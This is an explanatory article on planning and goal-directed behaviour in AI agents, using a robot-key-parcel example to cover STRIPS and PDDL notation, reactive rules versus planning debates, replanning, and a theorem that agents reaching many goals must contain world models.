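# Goal-directed behaviour and planning in artificial agents

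## What are goals, plans and goal-directed behaviour?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. Robots, game-playing programs and language models that operate computers are all examples. Many tasks that people want agents to do take more than one action. A robot that has to fetch a parcel from behind a locked door needs the key first, and either the robot or its builder has to work out that picking up the key helps it reach the parcel. Planning is the part of the field that studies how to predict what a series of actions would lead to before carrying any of them out. Aiello and Georgievski (2024), in *Introduction to AI Planning*, date its beginnings to about 1966, when researchers wanted to give a wheeled robot some autonomy. More recently, researchers have trained neural networks to act and studied whether they also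 plan. The two lines of research share many terms but don't always use them in the same sense, so a small example will help to define them.

### A robot, a key and a parcel

Rooms A, B and C lie in a row. The passage between A and B is open, and the door between B and C is locked. The robot and the key are in A, the parcel is in C, and the goal is to have the parcel in A. The robot can move between adjacent rooms, pick up and put down either object (it can hold both at once), and unlock the door when it is in B and holding the key. It cannot lock the door again. It can also switch any of ten lamps on or off from any room, but the lamps do not affect the parcel.

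A *state* is the set of facts included in the problem, as they stand at one moment: where the robot, the key and the parcel are, whether the door is unlocked, and which lamps are on. An *action* changes the world from one state to another. A *goal* is a condition on the state, and it usually specifies only part of it. The goal "the parcel is in A" does not specify where the key or the robot must end up, or whether the door must be unlocked, so many states satisfy it. A *plan* is a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to one that satisfies the goal.

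A plan gives a single sequence of actions, so one that begins with picking up the key in A is useless if someone moves the key to B before the robot starts. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each situation. An engineer can write the rule, a learning algorithm can find it by trial and error, or a planner can compute it. A *goal-conditioned policy* takes the goal as an input along with the situation, so the same rule can serve "parcel in A" today and "key in C" tomorrow.

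A *world model* is knowledge of which state is likely to follow each action in each state. Let P(s′ | s, a) be the true probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model as any estimate of these probabilities whose error stays within some bound ε. A robot that has a perfect record of where the parcel is now, but no idea what would happen if it picked the parcel up, has a representation of the state but no world model in this sense. The robotics literature of 1970 instead used "world model" for a description of a single state.

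In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from numerical feedback, the goal is usually written as a reward function instead of a condition. The function assigns a number to each experience, and the agent tries to make the (typically discounted) total as large as possible. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) treat rewards and logical conditions as different languages for goals and ask what such languages can express. A condition is easy to turn into a reward. If the robot loses one point per action until the parcel is in A, the shortest plan scores best. But Abel and Ho also restate an earlier theorem, which Abel worked on, showing that no reward function that depends only on the present step can match some ways of sorting policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones.

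A simple example illustrates the theorem. Suppose a robot on patrol passes two posts on every round and should raise its left arm at one and its right arm at the other, but either arm will do at either post. The rewards at the two posts add up. The two acceptable policies (left then right, right then left) therefore earn the same combined total as the two unacceptable ones (left twice, right twice), so no choice of rewards can make both acceptable policies earn more than both unacceptable ones. For fetching a parcel, by contrast, a condition on the state is enough.

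### Writing the problem down

One could describe the parcel world by listing every state and every transition between states. That works for three rooms and for little else. The notation that lasted came out of robot research at the Stanford Research Institute, where Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, described a new problem-solving program. STRIPS was the program's name and is now the name of the notation. In the simplified form that Aiello and Georgievski set out, a planning problem has four parts, ⟨F, O, I, G⟩:

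- F, a finite set of facts, each of which is true or false in any given state;
- O, the actions, each with its preconditions and effects;
- I, the facts that are true at the start;
- G, the facts that must be true at the end.

A state is the set of facts that are true in it. Any fact missing from the set counts as false, a convention called the closed-world assumption. Without the lamps, the parcel problem needs twelve facts: three for the robot's position, three each for the room where the key and the parcel lie, two for the robot holding them, and one for the door being unlocked. Each lamp adds one more. With the lamps off at the start, I is {robot-at(A), at(key, A), at(parcel, C)} and G is {at(parcel, A)}.

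An *action model* describes an action by what must hold first and what the action makes true or false. Here is the one for picking up the parcel in C:

```
pick-up(parcel, C)
  preconditions:  robot-at(C), at(parcel, C)
  add:            holding(parcel)
  delete:         at(parcel, C)
```

The robot can perform the action in any state that contains both preconditions. To get the next state, take out the deleted facts and then put in the added ones. In symbols, as Chen, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *AI Planning*, give the rule:

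s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

The order matters only when an action both deletes and adds the same fact, which then ends up true because the addition comes last. Aiello and Georgievski apply additions before deletions, which would make the fact false.

The model above does not mention the door or the lamps, so they are assumed to stay as they were. The 1970 note introduced this convention to deal with what AI researchers call the frame problem. In an earlier system by Green, which planned by proving theorems, a programmer had to supply special axioms for everything an action left unchanged. After each move of the robot, the program might have to prove that a box was still in the same place. Nilsson and Fikes decided to name only the relations that an action affects and assume that the rest carry over, so the program does not have to reason about ten irrelevant lamps after each action.

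The remaining models follow the same pattern. Moving from B to C requires robot-at(B) and unlocked, adds robot-at(C) and deletes robot-at(B); moving between A and B does not require unlocked. Unlocking requires robot-at(B) and holding(key), adds unlocked and deletes nothing. In practice, people write a schema with blanks, such as pick-up(object, room), and the program fills them in. That gives 17 concrete actions here, and 20 more for the lamps. The number of actions can grow quickly. In a freight example from Aiello and Georgievski, with 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations, a single "load" schema stands for 45 million actions.

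Since 1998 planners have had a standard notation, PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which a committee wrote for that year's planning competition. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998), in *PDDL*, meant it to express only the "physics" of a domain, that is, which actions are possible and what they do. Advice about which action to use for which goal stays out. A domain definition holds the action schemas, and a separate problem definition holds the objects, the initial state and the goal, so that one domain can serve any number of problems. The schema for picking things up looks like this:

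```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?o ?r)
  :precondition (and (robot-at ?r) (at ?o ?r))
  :effect (and (holding ?o) (not (at ?o ?r))))
```

PDDL uses effects that begin with "not" instead of a delete list, and it allows much that STRIPS does not. In the manual's example, moving a briefcase also moves whatever is inside it, which requires a conditional effect that a plain STRIPS planner could not process. The parcel problem avoids this difficulty by giving an object in the robot's hand no location, so when the robot moves, only the robot's position has to change. Such workarounds are useful because, according to the guide *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL*, most planners support only the STRIPS subset of PDDL or some small extension of it.

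### What makes the problem classical

Aiello and Georgievski list seven assumptions of *classical planning*. The set of states is finite. The planner knows the initial state completely. Every action has one certain outcome, and only the agent's actions change the state. A plan either satisfies the whole goal or fails. Plans are ordered sequences of actions, and there is no explicit representation of time.

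The parcel world meets all seven, but small changes would break them. If the key could be in either A or B and the robot doesn't know which, the initial state is no longer fully known. A gripper that sometimes slips makes the outcome of picking up uncertain. A caretaker who locks doors in the evening changes the world independently of the robot, and a delivery deadline means the plan must account for time. Chen and colleagues survey extensions of the notation for uncertainty, time and several agents, among others.

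### The shortest plan and the number of states

The shortest plan for the parcel problem has eight actions:

| Step | Action | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pick up the key in A | holding(key) | at(key, A) |
| 2 | Move from A to B | robot-at(B) | robot-at(A) |
| 3 | Unlock the door | unlocked | nothing |
| 4 | Move from B to C | robot-at(C) | robot-at(B) |
| 5 | Pick up the parcel in C | holding(parcel) | at(parcel, C) |
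| 6 | Move from C to B | robot-at(B) | robot-at(C) |
| 7 | Move from B to A | robot-at(A) | robot-at(B) |
| 8 | Put down the parcel in A | at(parcel, A) | holding(parcel) |

The shortest plan has eight actions. The robot needs four moves to get to C and back, and two actions to pick up the parcel and put it down. To enter C, it must also pick up the key and unlock the door. With only four moves, the robot can carry out these eight actions in just one order.

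The robot can bring about 54 states, and the goal holds in 12 of them. While the door is locked, the robot can be in A or B, the key can be in A, in B or in the robot's hand, and the parcel can only be in C, which gives 2 × 3 × 1 = 6 states. Once the door is unlocked, the robot can be in any of the three rooms, and the key and the parcel can each be in any of the three rooms or in the robot's hand, which gives 3 × 4 × 4 = 48 states.

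Each lamp doubles the number of states, so adding ten lamps increases it from 54 to 54 × 1,024 = 55,296. The shortest plan is still the same eight actions, and the task is harder only for a method that does not identify which facts are relevant.

### Strategic and tactical goals

Having the parcel in A is a *strategic goal*, the intended final result of a long series of actions. Having the key in hand and having the door unlocked are *tactical goals*, short-range goals that are steps towards that result. The distinction comes from *Goal-dependent Learning*, a chapter of Foner's thesis on agents that learn in small simulated worlds. The difference is one of scale, and Foner allows for goals in between. For a robot with a hundred parcels to deliver, delivering this parcel would be one step towards a larger goal.

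Foner's own program uses only tactical goals. To identify an object, the simulated agent first scans until the object falls in the sharp central region of its vision, then centres it, then compares its details with a target description. A simple mechanism switches from each goal to the next. The program does not represent the whole chain of goals; it only has a marker on the last one that makes it record a success. So an agent can pursue a strategic goal without representing it, because the programmer who linked the steps had that goal in mind. Richens and colleagues, by contrast, define the goal itself as an ordered sequence of sub-goals or a choice between such sequences. Their example is a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault.

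Foner argues that goal-oriented behaviour "leads immediately into the realm of planning", because reaching a goal takes a series of behaviours in all but trivially simple worlds. This is hard to dispute if planning means only that there is a sequence to get right, but it does not follow that the agent works out the sequence beforehand.

### Reaching, adapting and planning

A robot that plays back a recording of the eight actions delivers the parcel every time, as long as everything starts in the same place. If someone moves the key to B, the first action fails. If someone changes the goal to "parcel in B", the robot still carries the parcel to A. Its behaviour achieves the original goal without being directed at it. A robot can also be trying to get the parcel but have no way of doing so, for example because the key is lost. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises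 the question of how to tell having a goal from being able to achieve it.

Psychologists require more than success to call behaviour goal-directed. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) gives two criteria: the subject should act on knowledge of what the action leads to, and should want that outcome at the moment of choice. To test the first, experimenters train an animal to press a lever for food, then make the food equally available whether or not it presses. To test the second, they use devaluation, making the food unpalatable after training and checking whether the animal still presses when no food is delivered. An animal that keeps pressing regardless is acting from habit. *Hierarchical Action Control* defines an action as goal-directed only if it is sensitive to both changes.

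Training alone can turn goal-directed behaviour into habit. Dolan and Dayan describe an experiment by Tricomi and colleagues in which one group of people had a little practice at acting for a reward and another had a lot. After the reward was devalued, only the first group's behaviour still tracked its value. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that an experimenter can mistake a goal-directed action for a habit if people keep acting because they still want the supposedly devalued outcome.

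Sensitivity of this kind is adaptation, which does not require planning, although Vázquez-Millán and colleagues, in passing, describe goal-directed actions as "planned and performed" to achieve desired outcomes. A robot could have a large table that lists the right action for every state and every goal anyone might give it. If someone moved the key or asked for the parcel in B, the robot would adapt at once by reading a different line, without working out any consequences. Someone may have planned in order to fill in the table, but the robot itself does not plan. The table fails if the rules of the world change, for example because a new lock opens only from A. Every line that involves the door then needs rewriting, whereas a planner needs one corrected action model.

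*Planning* is choosing actions by first using a model to work out their consequences. The term describes how an agent chooses its actions and does not imply that its behaviour will be successful or flexible. For example, a robot that plans carefully can still fail to unlock a door if its model of the lock is wrong.

### Learning with and without a model

The same contrast divides reinforcement learning. A *model-based* learner uses experience to build a world model and then plans with it. In Dolan and Dayan's account, it constructs a tree of possible future actions and states, starting from the present state, and looks for the choices with the highest total value. A *model-free* learner instead stores estimates of long-run reward. After each step, it corrects the last estimate using the reward it has just received and its own prediction for the state it has just entered. Choosing then takes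 little computation, whereas a model-based learner's tree soon becomes too large to search as it gets deeper. But stored values reflect past rewards, so if an outcome loses its value, a model-free agent has to find out by experience, while a model-based one can change its choice immediately. In the parcel world, a model-free learner with a separate entry for each state would have to learn about 55,296 states instead of 54 because of the lamps. The label "model-free" describes the training method, in which nobody gives the agent a world model or explicitly teaches it one. The agent may still acquire one, and Richens and colleagues point to mounting evidence that some do.

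## Does pursuing a distant goal require planning?

Foner's argument in *Goal-dependent Learning* that goal-oriented behaviour leads into planning can be written as two premises and a conclusion:

- In any world that isn't trivially simple, an agent needs several behaviours in a suitable order to reach a strategic goal.
- An agent can get the order right only by planning it.
- So in any such world, an agent that reaches strategic goals must plan.

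Foner does not state the middle premise, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it. He may have meant something weaker. In the introduction to the whole thesis, *Paying Attention to What's Important* (1994), he says only that the number of tactical goals on the way to a strategic one "may determine" whether a robot has to plan.

The parcel robot needs a sequence of actions, since it can't deliver the parcel in fewer than eight. How hard it is to find a sequence that works is a separate question. Foner's simulated agent moves an eye over a small grid. For the easiest goals, a random permitted action had a 10 to 20 per cent chance of reaching the goal at once. Even when the object had to be exactly in the centre of vision, random actions took about 13.4 steps on average. The parcel robot could also succeed by luck, but it would take far longer, since ten of the twelve actions available at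 the start switch a lamp.

### Getting the order right without planning

Foner himself describes creatures that don't fit the middle premise. A simple animal that is hungry eats the food near it, and he presumes that evolution has wired in the connection between the goal and the action. *Computational Models of Planning* (Geffner, 2013) treats such built-in responses, along with learned ones, as alternatives to planning.

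Playing a game well doesn't prove that a program is planning, either. The online essay *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* repeats an example by Rohin Shah, who writes about AI safety, in which two programs play tic-tac-toe. One uses minimax, a procedure that works out how the game could continue after each move. The other makes identical moves by looking up every position in a giant table. A commenter on the essay describes an agent that doesn't even have a table and gets out of a maze by keeping its right hand on the wall. This works in any maze whose walls all join up. The agent may need to make a thousand correct turns to get out, and it has no map for planning them.

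The middle premise is therefore false as a general claim, because some agents reach distant goals by following rules that they did not derive from a model. This does not settle which tasks such rules can cover or how many rules are needed, and AI researchers argued about both questions in the late 1980s.

### Pengi and universal plans

Chapman (1989) writes in *Penguins Can Make Cake* that AI had until recently taken for granted that activity comes from making plans and executing them. He and several others independently came to doubt this in 1985. His main evidence was Pengi, a program that he and Philip Agre wrote to play the video game Pengo. In the game, as Spector describes it in *Situated Activity*, a penguin moves through a maze of ice blocks while bees chase it and kill it if they get close. Both the penguin and the bees can kick blocks to make them slide, so the maze keeps changing.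 Agre and Chapman (1987), in *Pengi*, call the program's play "apparently planful", although the program has no explicit model of the world.

In Agre's account, an agent continually decides what to do now, and very simple machinery can produce organised behaviour because the environment is itself regular. He describes the structure of behaviour as emerging from the interaction between agent and environment rather than from executing a plan. He counts the roboticist Rodney Brooks as part of the same movement. Brooks later published the essay *Intelligence without representation* (1991). Doing without representation is more radical than doing without plans, since an agent could represent its present surroundings in detail and still not plan.

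Critics sometimes attacked a stronger claim than Agre and Chapman made. In *Situated Action*, Vera and Simon (1993) contested the view that planning and representation are irrelevant to everyday activity. Agre and Chapman had written that nobody could doubt that people often make and follow plans, but they denied that plans explain most of what people do from moment to moment.

*Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (Schoppers, 1987) proposed another way to avoid planning during action. Unlike a classical planner, Schoppers's planner receives no initial state, only a goal and action schemas. It therefore cannot commit to one course of events and must specify a suitable reaction for every situation it anticipates. The resulting "universal plan" also identifies which facts the robot must monitor at each moment. If someone sabotages the robot by undoing part of its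 work, the robot reacts to the new situation.

In the terms used here, a universal plan is a policy for one goal. A robot's success with such a plan is not evidence that planning was unnecessary, because a planner had to compute the policy first. With Pengi, human designers did the corresponding work, and Chapman says most of that work was describing and exploiting the game's regularities.

### Ginsberg's counting argument

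Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning*, objected that universal plans would be too large to store. He assumed an agent with n sensors, each of which reads either on or off, and a possible actions. If the readings are independent of each other, there are 2^n situations. In each situation a universal plan must select some combination of actions, out of 2^a, so there are

(2^a)^(2^n)

different universal plans. Ginsberg then counted the circuits that might implement one. Suppose a circuit has g gates, each with two inputs. There are 16 types of gate, and each of the 2g gate inputs and a outputs can connect to any of g + n signals. That gives at most

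16^g × (g + n)^(2g + a)

circuits. There are far more universal plans than small circuits, so most universal plans have no small circuit.

For example, if a = 1, the circuit only has to decide whether to act. With ten sensors, there are 2^1,024 universal plans, or about 10^308, but at most about 10^85 circuits of twenty gates. For there to be as many circuits as plans, the circuits need about 60 gates with ten sensors, about 31,000 with twenty, and about 20 million with thirty. Ginsberg concludes that the number of gates needed grows on the order of 2^n.

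His assumption that the sensor readings are independent makes the problem look larger than it usually is. In the parcel world with ten lamps, the 22 facts would give 4,194,304 situations if they could vary freely, but only 55,296 can occur. Either way, the number of situations grows exponentially with the number of lamps.

The more serious difficulty is that the argument concerns an arbitrary universal plan, picked from all those that are mathematically possible, and nobody wants an arbitrary plan. Chapman replies that the same count would show computer vision to be impossible, because an arbitrary function of a million pixels also needs an astronomically large circuit. Vision is possible because images have structure. Ginsberg himself notes that a computer running a planner is also a collection of gates, and asks why his argument does not show that planning is impossible too. He answers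 that people manage to figure out what to do, so a machine might too, provided that the world behaves predictably. But the same predictability could make a universal plan's rules compact enough to be practical. The counting argument therefore gives no reason to prefer planning or rules without looking at particular tasks.

### Fruitcake and the baby

Ginsberg's example of such a task was a robot that must stack nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". There are more than 9! = 362,880 possible situations, and he thought a universal plan would have to handle too many of them separately. Nils Nilsson had produced a universal plan for the task, but only by adding sensors designed for it, such as one that detects how much of the word is complete.

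Chapman wrote a program called Blockhead in a day to show that this pessimism was misplaced. It copies any stack of blocks it is shown, and he ran it with 45 blocks, which have about 10^56 arrangements. Its decisions come from a circuit of 152 gates. The circuit controls a simulated visual system that can place a few markers on the scene and move them around, and Blockhead works as follows:

1. It puts a marker on any block and moves it down to the block that rests on the table. It then jumps the marker to the right until there is nothing further to the right. The marker is now at the bottom of the stack to be copied.
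2. It finds another block with the same letter and marks that too.
3. If anything is on top of the second block, it moves those blocks to the table one at a time.
4. It puts the block in place on the new stack, moves the first marker up by one block and repeats the process, until the marker is in empty space.

Blockhead never needs to distinguish most of the 10^56 arrangements. When it clears a block, it only matters that something is on top, not which blocks. It also uses markers to track its progress, so it can act differently in two situations that look the same. Ginsberg defined a universal plan as a function of the current sensor readings alone, which excludes this use of markers. Chapman also rejects the label "reactive" for Pengi.

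One could object that the 152 gates do not include the visual system, which does much of the computation, and that this is Nilsson's trick again. Chapman replies that the markers are not specific to the task, apart from the ability to read letters, and that there is evidence for similar operations in human vision. He admits that the program reads the positions of the blocks directly from its data instead of seeing them. Even so, the work of following a marker up a stack grows with the height of the stack and not with the number of arrangements, so Blockhead is a good answer to the fruitcake example.

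It answers Ginsberg's other example less well. Schoppers had imagined a baby wandering around and knocking over the blocks. Ginsberg supposes that you put down the first block, go to get the second, and find that the baby has moved the first. You put it back, and the baby moves it again. An agent with a fixed set of reactions may keep putting the block back forever. A person would soon try something else, such as carrying both blocks at once or locking the baby in the bathroom. Which of these is sensible depends on many details, such as whether the baby is yours. It is hard to see how a short list of rules could cover such cases. Chapman accepts that Pengi fails in some new situations and that many tasks require people to make and use plans.

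Ginsberg also conceded that rules which are only approximately right suit fast activities such as locomotion and video games, and he had no objection to preparing for every reasonably likely contingency. By the end of the exchange, in *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989), he distinguished rules that cover only some situations and mainly store the results of earlier planning from rules meant to cover all situations, which were the target of his criticism.

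A later mathematical result supports him on that point. In *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, Jonsson and Backstrom call a universal plan complete, in the weakest of their senses, if it eventually reaches the goal from every state from which the goal can be reached. They show that universal plans that are both small and quick to use cannot be complete for all planning problems, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. This holds even when actions never make a fact false and have at most two preconditions. Completeness is easy to achieve if the plan can be either large or slow. A huge decision tree can store the right action for every state and still find it quickly, while a small but slower program can run a planner at every step and output only the first action of the plan.

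Their theorem is about what is possible across all problems, and says nothing against a short list of rules for a particular one.

### Nine rules for the parcel

The parcel world has a short list of this kind. At each step the robot goes down it and obeys the first rule that applies:

1. If the parcel is in A, stop.
2. If you are holding the parcel in A, put it down.
3. If you are holding the parcel elsewhere, move one room towards A.
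4. If you are in the same room as the parcel, pick it up.
5. If the door is unlocked, move one room towards the parcel.
6. If you are holding the key in B, unlock the door.
7. If you are holding the key in A, move to B.
8. If you are in the same room as the key, pick it up.
9. Otherwise, move to the room where the key is.

From the original starting state, these rules produce the same eight actions as the shortest plan. They also work from all 54 states that the robot can bring about. If someone takes the parcel out of the robot's hand and leaves it in B, rules 4 and 5 get it back. No rule mentions a lamp, so the number of lamps makes no difference.

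| | Look-up table | Rules | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the robot stores | 54 entries | 9 rules | Models of 17 actions |
| The same with ten lamps | 55,296 entries | 9 rules | Models of 37 actions |
| Someone moves the key to B | Another entry applies | Another rule applies | The robot must plan again |
| The new goal is "key in C" | Someone must supply a new table | Someone must supply new rules | Someone must supply the new goal |
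| Work before each action | One look-up | Up to 9 checks | A search, unless a plan is ready |

The rules do best as long as the goal stays the same. Suppose the goal changes to having the key in C. A planner with the same action models finds a plan with five actions: pick up the key, move to B, unlock the door, move to C and put down the key. The robot with the nine rules still fetches the parcel.

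Some changes to the goal require only small edits to the list. If the parcel should go to B, one can replace A with B in the first three rules. Leaving the destination blank and filling it in each time would make the list a simple goal-conditioned policy. The key needs a different list. Six rules are enough, but whoever writes them has to know that the key opens the door and that the open door leads to C. The action models contain this information. The list includes an instruction to unlock the door (rule 6), but it does not record what unlocking the door achieves.

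Goals that interact are harder to handle with rules written in advance. Suppose the parcel should end up in A and the key in C. A programmer with separate rules for each goal might have the robot deal with the parcel first and then the key. The robot would deliver the parcel after eight actions with the key still in its hand, then walk back to C and put the key down, for a total of eleven actions. A planner given both goals together would find that the robot can leave the key in C when it collects the parcel, which takes nine actions. A programmer could write rules for this combination too, but would have to notice the shortcut first.

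A program could also write the new rules, as Schoppers proposed. His *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (1989) describes universal plans as a cache, a store of answers computed earlier. The cache uses more memory so that the robot can choose its next action faster. The stored answers can be used many times if the goal rarely changes, but if the goal changes every few minutes, the robot has to compute a new set each time and will never use most of it.

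### Planning once or at every step

A planner has its own weakness when the world changes. Geffner points out that a classical plan is an open-loop controller, meaning that the agent doesn't use observations once it starts. Kaelbling (1987), in *An Architecture For Intelligent Reactive Systems*, considers this acceptable for simple tasks in carefully engineered environments, but not for more intelligent agents in other environments. The obvious remedy is to plan again. If someone moves the key to B before the robot starts, the robot can follow a new plan that goes to B first and still takes eight actions.

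Foner compared the two extremes in his thesis. In some runs, the agent made one plan and carried it out. He calls this ballistic planning, after movements such as the eye's quick jumps, which aren't corrected on the way. In other runs, the agent replanned the whole route after each action. Planning once takes less computation, if the agent can produce a whole plan at all. Replanning lets the agent correct for wrong predictions and for changes in the world.

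Foner's results slightly favour replanning. He had the agent try to centre an object in its vision, with about fifty real attempts in each run. With everything it had learned available, the agent succeeded as planned 46 times without replanning and 44 times with it. Successful plans averaged 1.14 actions with replanning and 1.61 without. This difference may partly reflect how he measured it, because a plan made halfway to the goal is bound to be short. Foner also concludes that replanning does not help an agent that knows very little, but the number of successes does not clearly support this. With the smallest store of knowledge in the comparison, the agent succeeded 27 times with replanning and 19 times without. However, many of its plans at that stage began with a rule that ignored the current situation, so some of the successes were probably luck.

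Replanning also caused a new kind of failure, a loop in which the agent took an action, made a new plan that began by undoing it, and then returned to the first plan. One loop that Foner observed took four actions to repeat. Such loops were fairly rare, and none occurred in the runs just described, but an agent caught in one would never reach the goal. Foner therefore counted how often the agent had replanned and abandoned the attempt above a limit. He considered stopping as soon as any plan came up twice, but the same plan may be right again after an unpredictable event sets the agent back.

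Loops can occur even if the action models are perfect and every plan would work. In an example adapted from Jonsson and Backstrom, when a lamp is off, the planner returns a plan to switch it on and then fetch the parcel. When the lamp is on, the planner returns a plan to switch it off and then fetch the parcel. Either plan would succeed in nine actions if carried out, but a robot that replans after every action switches the lamp on and off forever. A planner that always returns a shortest plan avoids this, because each action leaves the robot one step closer to the goal, as long as the action has the expected effect. However, finding a shortest plan can take much more computation than finding any plan at all.

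An agent can also compromise between the two extremes. It can follow its plan and replan only if it detects signs of trouble, which Foner says was a common approach, or it can leave later parts of the plan open. *Reasoning and Planning In Dynamic Domains* (Georgeff, Lansky and Schoppers, 1987) describes a mobile robot that only partly works out its plans before acting. In the parcel example, such a robot might plan to get the key and unlock the door, and decide later how to carry the parcel back.

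### When planning is worth the effort

Planning is most useful when goals change often and affect one another. Even in the parcel world, a customer could specify a room for the parcel, the key, both or neither, and ask for each of the ten lamps to be on, off or in either state. That makes 944,783 possible goals, excluding the empty request. A table covering all of them would need over 50 billion entries, while a planner could use the same 37 action models for every goal. A programmer could still handle the lamps with one general rule, since switching a lamp never interferes with anything else. Planning is worthwhile because of combinations like "parcel in A and key in C", where pursuing one part of the goal can affect the other.

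Planning also has an advantage in new situations, for a similar reason. Geffner calls hardwired systems brittle because their programmers cannot anticipate everything. A planner can combine familiar actions in an order that nobody has considered, but it can use only the actions it has models of. A robot cannot plan to lock a baby in the bathroom unless it has a model of closing doors and some knowledge of how a closed door affects a baby.

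Planning is also valuable when mistakes have serious consequences. Suppose the door in the parcel world shut and locked behind the robot, and could still be unlocked only from B. A robot that learned by trial and error would discover this by getting trapped in C. A planner with an accurate model would predict, before the robot moved, that entering C would trap it.

Finally, the agent needs time to plan. Chapman says that no planner could survive in Pengo, where the bees keep moving while the program deliberates. A chess player may have several minutes for a move, and can use them to follow one promising line without preparing for every possible reply. A table gives the same answer however long the agent has. Ginsberg suggests defining cognitive behaviour as behaviour that an agent can improve with more mental effort.

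Many agents need to respond quickly at some moments and think carefully at others. Nilsson suggested making "plan" one of the actions that a set of rules can recommend, so that the agent plans only when it has no ready response. Chapman thought such hybrids would be useless because planning took so much computation and reactive systems were so short-sighted. Robot builders combined the two anyway, because their robots had to respond to sudden changes and nobody could prepare a plan for every situation in advance.

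## Must an agent that can reach many goals know how its world works?

The nine rules for fetching the parcel work without a world model, but they serve only one goal. Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent can reach many different goals, its policy must contain an approximate world model. Anyone who knows what the agent would do for enough different goals can calculate the model from that information. The result does not depend on the agent's internal design or training, and it challenges Brooks's view that intelligent behaviour does not require explicit representations of the world.

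### The environment, the goals and the agent

The theorem covers environments with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent can see the full state, and the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) stay the same over time. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other.

The parcel world does not meet the last condition, because the robot cannot lock the door again. Suppose the robot can also lock the door when it is in B and holding the key. Suppose too that its gripper sometimes slips, so an attempt to pick up the parcel works with probability 0.7 and otherwise changes nothing. A world model has to include this probability.

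A goal in the theorem can specify actions as well as states, and it can require something now, at the next step or eventually. Like the maintenance robot's goal, it can also be a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between sequences. The number of sub-goals in a sequence is its *depth*. In another example from Richens and colleagues, a robot has to clean the kitchen and the living room in either order and then return to its charging station. This goal is a choice between two sequences, each of depth three.

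The agent is a goal-conditioned policy. It may take into account everything that has happened so far, and it always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. It does not have to be perfect. For every goal of depth n or less, it must satisfy

P(agent reaches the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent reaches the goal)

where δ is the *failure rate*. If the best possible agent would reach some goal 80 per cent of the time, an agent with δ = 0.25 has to reach it at least 60 per cent of the time. Because the standard is relative, bad luck that no agent could avoid does not count as failure.

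### How choices reveal a probability

The proof relies on offering the agent a choice between two goals that it cannot both achieve. In the parcel world, one could offer the robot these alternatives:

- switch lamp 1 first, then try ten times to pick up the parcel and succeed at most k times;
- switch lamp 2 first, then try ten times to pick up the parcel and succeed more than k times.

Switching a lamp merely commits the robot to one alternative. Before each attempt, the robot must return to the same state, for example by putting the parcel down again. It can always do this because every state is reachable and there is no time limit. It can't affect how often the gripper slips, so its chance of success depends only on which lamp it switches first.

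With a gripper that works 70 per cent of the time, the chances are as follows.

| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Switch lamp 2 |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Switch lamp 2 |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Switch lamp 1 |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Switch lamp 1 |

A perfect robot switches from lamp 2 to lamp 1 when k reaches 7. Dividing 7 by the ten attempts gives an estimate of 0.7 for the probability of success. In general, the switch happens at the median number of successes, which is always close to the true probability times the number of attempts. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state gives the whole world model. The robot never has to make the ten attempts, because the procedure uses only its first action.

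An imperfect robot may sometimes choose the worse alternative, but not if it is much worse. With δ = 0.5, the robot can choose either lamp when k is 6 or 7, because the worse alternative still has more than half the chance of the better one. When k is 5 or 8, it must choose the better one. So the change comes at 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate is between 0.6 and 0.8.

### How accurate the model must be

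Each attempt adds two sub-goals, one for getting into position and acting and one for the outcome. With the lamp at the start, ten attempts make a goal of depth 21. For a true probability p and an estimate p̂, Richens and colleagues prove that

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The table shows this limit for an event that happens half the time.

| Maximum depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error when p = 0.5 |
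|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 101 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 501 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 201 | 0 | 0.05 |

To halve the error, the agent must handle goals about four times as deep. Even an agent with δ = 0.9, which may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, has to know a surprising amount. With 250 attempts, one alternative is usually far more than ten times as likely as the other, so the agent has to choose the likelier one to reach even a tenth of the best success rate.

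If an action's outcome is certain, p is 0 or 1 and the formula gives an error of zero. But for an event that happens once in a hundred times, the largest possible error at n = 51 and δ = 0 is about 0.02, twice the event's probability. An agent can therefore meet the standard and still treat the event as impossible.

Richens and colleagues' procedure works out an agent's world model from its policy and goals. They compare it with two more familiar procedures. Planning works out a policy from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning works out an agent's goal from its policy and a world model.

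### Agents that look one step ahead

For p = 0.5, no estimate can be wrong by more than 0.5, so the formula is informative only for goals deeper than three, where its bound falls below 0.5. The lack of a useful bound for shallower goals might just be a weakness of the proof, so Richens and colleagues considered short-sighted agents separately. Their second theorem proves that if an agent pursues only goals about the very next state, and pursues them perfectly, its policy puts no limit on any transition probability.

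For example, if someone asks the robot to be holding the parcel at the next step, it should try to pick the parcel up. This is the right choice whether the gripper works 70 per cent of the time or 7 per cent, because no other action would work. The agent has to know which action is best, but not how likely that action is to succeed. The proof uses an extreme case, a world in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is optimal in that world, so the agent's choices are compatible with any probabilities.

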